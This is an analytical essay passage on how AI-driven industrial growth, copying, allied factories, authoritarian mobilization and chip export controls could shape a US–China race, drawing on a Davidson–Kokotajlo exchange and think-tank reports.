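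Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that copying would be far too slow. Engineers reverse-engineer foreign products at human speed, so if the leader's technology advances a hundred times faster than normal, a product will be obsolete by the time they have copied it. Leaks should also become rarer, because few people would know the secrets once AI did the research. A human spy can't join a team of AI researchers in a data center.

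Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. It turned out that Kokotajlo was imagining a world in which only one country has superintelligent AI, while Davidson was imagining one in which everybody has something close to it. Davidson granted that if AI improved itself very rapidly, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that Germany might then be unable to keep up even if it used Chinese AI.

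Davidson and Kokotajlo's remaining disagreement was mostly about the transition. Davidson pointed out that the burst of software progress would eventually slow down, and other countries would then get equally good AI. If industry still had years of growth ahead, those countries would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the software burst and the industrial growth to overlap, so that the leader already has more than half of the useful industry by the time other countries have equally good AI.

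A six-month lead shows how much this matters:

| Doubling time of physical output | Growth during a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4-fold |
| 3 months | 4-fold |
| 1 month | 64-fold |

Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AI matches people at every task, though he later added that faster doubling becomes more plausible if software has already improved enormously. If doubling takes a year, Kokotajlo's scenario fails for any country that starts with much less than half of the world's industry. The scenario requires doubling times of about three months or less, faster than even the most optimistic estimates based on existing technology. Copying therefore seems likely to prevent this scenario unless new technology lets factories reproduce far faster than anyone can build them now.

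Space could also affect the race, but mainly after the transition, because a country would first need enough industry to build things there. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could grow enormously. A November 2026 Forethought podcast discusses whether an American lead in space could make up for a Chinese lead on Earth, given that SpaceX might soon give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity.

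### American AI in foreign factories

The United States doesn't have to build all the factories that its AI labor could use. Davidson expects most manufacturing to happen in other countries even if the United States has a big lead in AI, because they have most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials. For example, American AI could direct workers in Germany to build robots with existing German machines. That would be much quicker than building new factories in Ohio and training people to run them.

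Allies' use of American AI would also change how large a lead the United States needs. If China has three times as much industry as the United States, but Japan, Germany and South Korea use American AI in their factories, China should be compared with all four countries combined. If the two sides were about equal, b would be close to 1 and almost any lead in AI would be enough. Rhodium Group argues on other grounds that no single country, including the United States, can match China's scale, and that only a coalition could.

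The profits may not go to the United States, though. If several American AI companies compete to supply a German manufacturer, the price of AI labor falls and the manufacturer keeps most of the gain. A single supplier can charge much more. In both cases the robots are in Germany, where the government can tax them and engineers can study them, and the next generation will probably come from there too. A coalition strategy therefore improves the allies' chances of staying ahead of China but makes the United States less likely to outgrow its allies.

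The allies may not choose American AI either. Rhodium describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline for every user days after its launch, when someone found a way around its safeguards. This worried foreign governments and companies that depended on American models. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models and run them on their own computers, so nobody else can switch them off. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the website Hugging Face in 2025, compared with 31 percent for American ones. A factory that needs its AI every day might well prefer a slightly worse model that it can keep using.

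The same argument about complements implies that American AI labor might earn the most in China, which has more factories than any other country. Some of this trade already happens, since Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign data centers. If the US government stopped the trade completely, American AI companies would lose a large market and Chinese manufacturers would lose access to the best models. The harm to China would depend on how far behind its own models were. If they were three months behind, China could easily manage without American AI.

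### Whether authoritarian states would build faster

In an earlier Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build human-level AI but still win the industrial race. The idea is worth taking seriously because permits, lawsuits and local opposition cause much of the delay in American projects, and an authoritarian government can override them. Such a government can also make households save more.

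Under Binder's formula, a government that raised the share of output invested in automated industry from 13 to 40 percent would shorten the first doubling from 4.7 years to 2.9. Those 1.8 years would cancel most of a rival's 2-year lead in AI.

China may also face less resistance from workers. Chen explains that the cities where most Chinese AI companies are located rely heavily on migrants, who usually don't have local residency rights. City officials have no formal political responsibility for these migrants, so they have little reason to slow the adoption of AI when it takes the migrants' jobs. In the United States, workers who lose their jobs can vote against the politicians who allowed it.

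China's ability to mobilize the whole country has drawbacks. The Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia quotes Chen's view that Chinese campaigns can lead to reckless investment and far more capacity than needed, and he sees the same price competition beginning among makers of humanoids. Some of that excess capacity would be useful in an industrial explosion, when machinery would always be in short supply. But building the wrong factories would waste steel and construction crews, which would then be the scarcest resources. A single leader can also stop a technology across the whole country at once if he sees it as a threat.

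Democracies have also built quickly when they felt threatened, as the United States did with tanks in the Second World War. The more important difference may be in the early years, before voters can see that they are in a race. An authoritarian government could start building based on a forecast, while a democratic one might have to wait until a rival's growth frightened the public. That delay could decide the race if the transition takes 3 years.

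### What chip controls buy

American controls on AI chips delay China by slowing the growth of its computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would have more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Refusing to sell those chips therefore delays China by up to two or three years. The actual delay is probably shorter, because China also smuggles chips and rents them abroad.

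If physical output doubles every year, a lead of two to three years amounts to a 4- to 8-fold advantage in output. If it doubles every four years, the same lead amounts to a 1.4- to 1.7-fold advantage. The case for strict controls is therefore strongest if the transition is short. The case also depends on when the transition starts. Controls that hold China back until 2029 would be valuable if AI could do nearly all cognitive work by 2028, but much less so if AI reached that point in 2035 and China had its own advanced chips by then.

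In a transition of about ten years, the value of the controls depends on how the United States uses the time they provide. A 2-year delay is shorter than the current wait for a large gas turbine. If American companies used it only to improve their models, China would get similar models before most of the industrial work was done. The United States would gain more if it and its allies used the time to expand production of magnets, reducers, transformers and robots, and the factories would still be useful after the controls stopped working.

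The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Chen says that domestic suppliers had less than 10 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before the 2022 controls and reached nearly 50 percent in three years. The controls would have raised that share even if Chinese production had hardly grown, because they also kept foreign chips out. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output suggests that Chinese suppliers now have half of a small market. The extra incentive probably does the United States little harm over two or three years. Over thirty years, it could help create a complete Chinese chip industry, in which case the controls would have ended the American advantage in AI workers sooner than free trade would have.

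The US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would press allies to stop repairing advanced chipmaking machines in China. Rhodium Group expects that China could retaliate by restricting magnets, tungsten or other materials. China would have fewer AI workers if it lost the machines. A magnet shortage would leave the United States with fewer robots for its AI workers to use. The robot shortage would matter more in a longer transition, because China would have more time to replace the machines, while American industry would need magnets from the first year.
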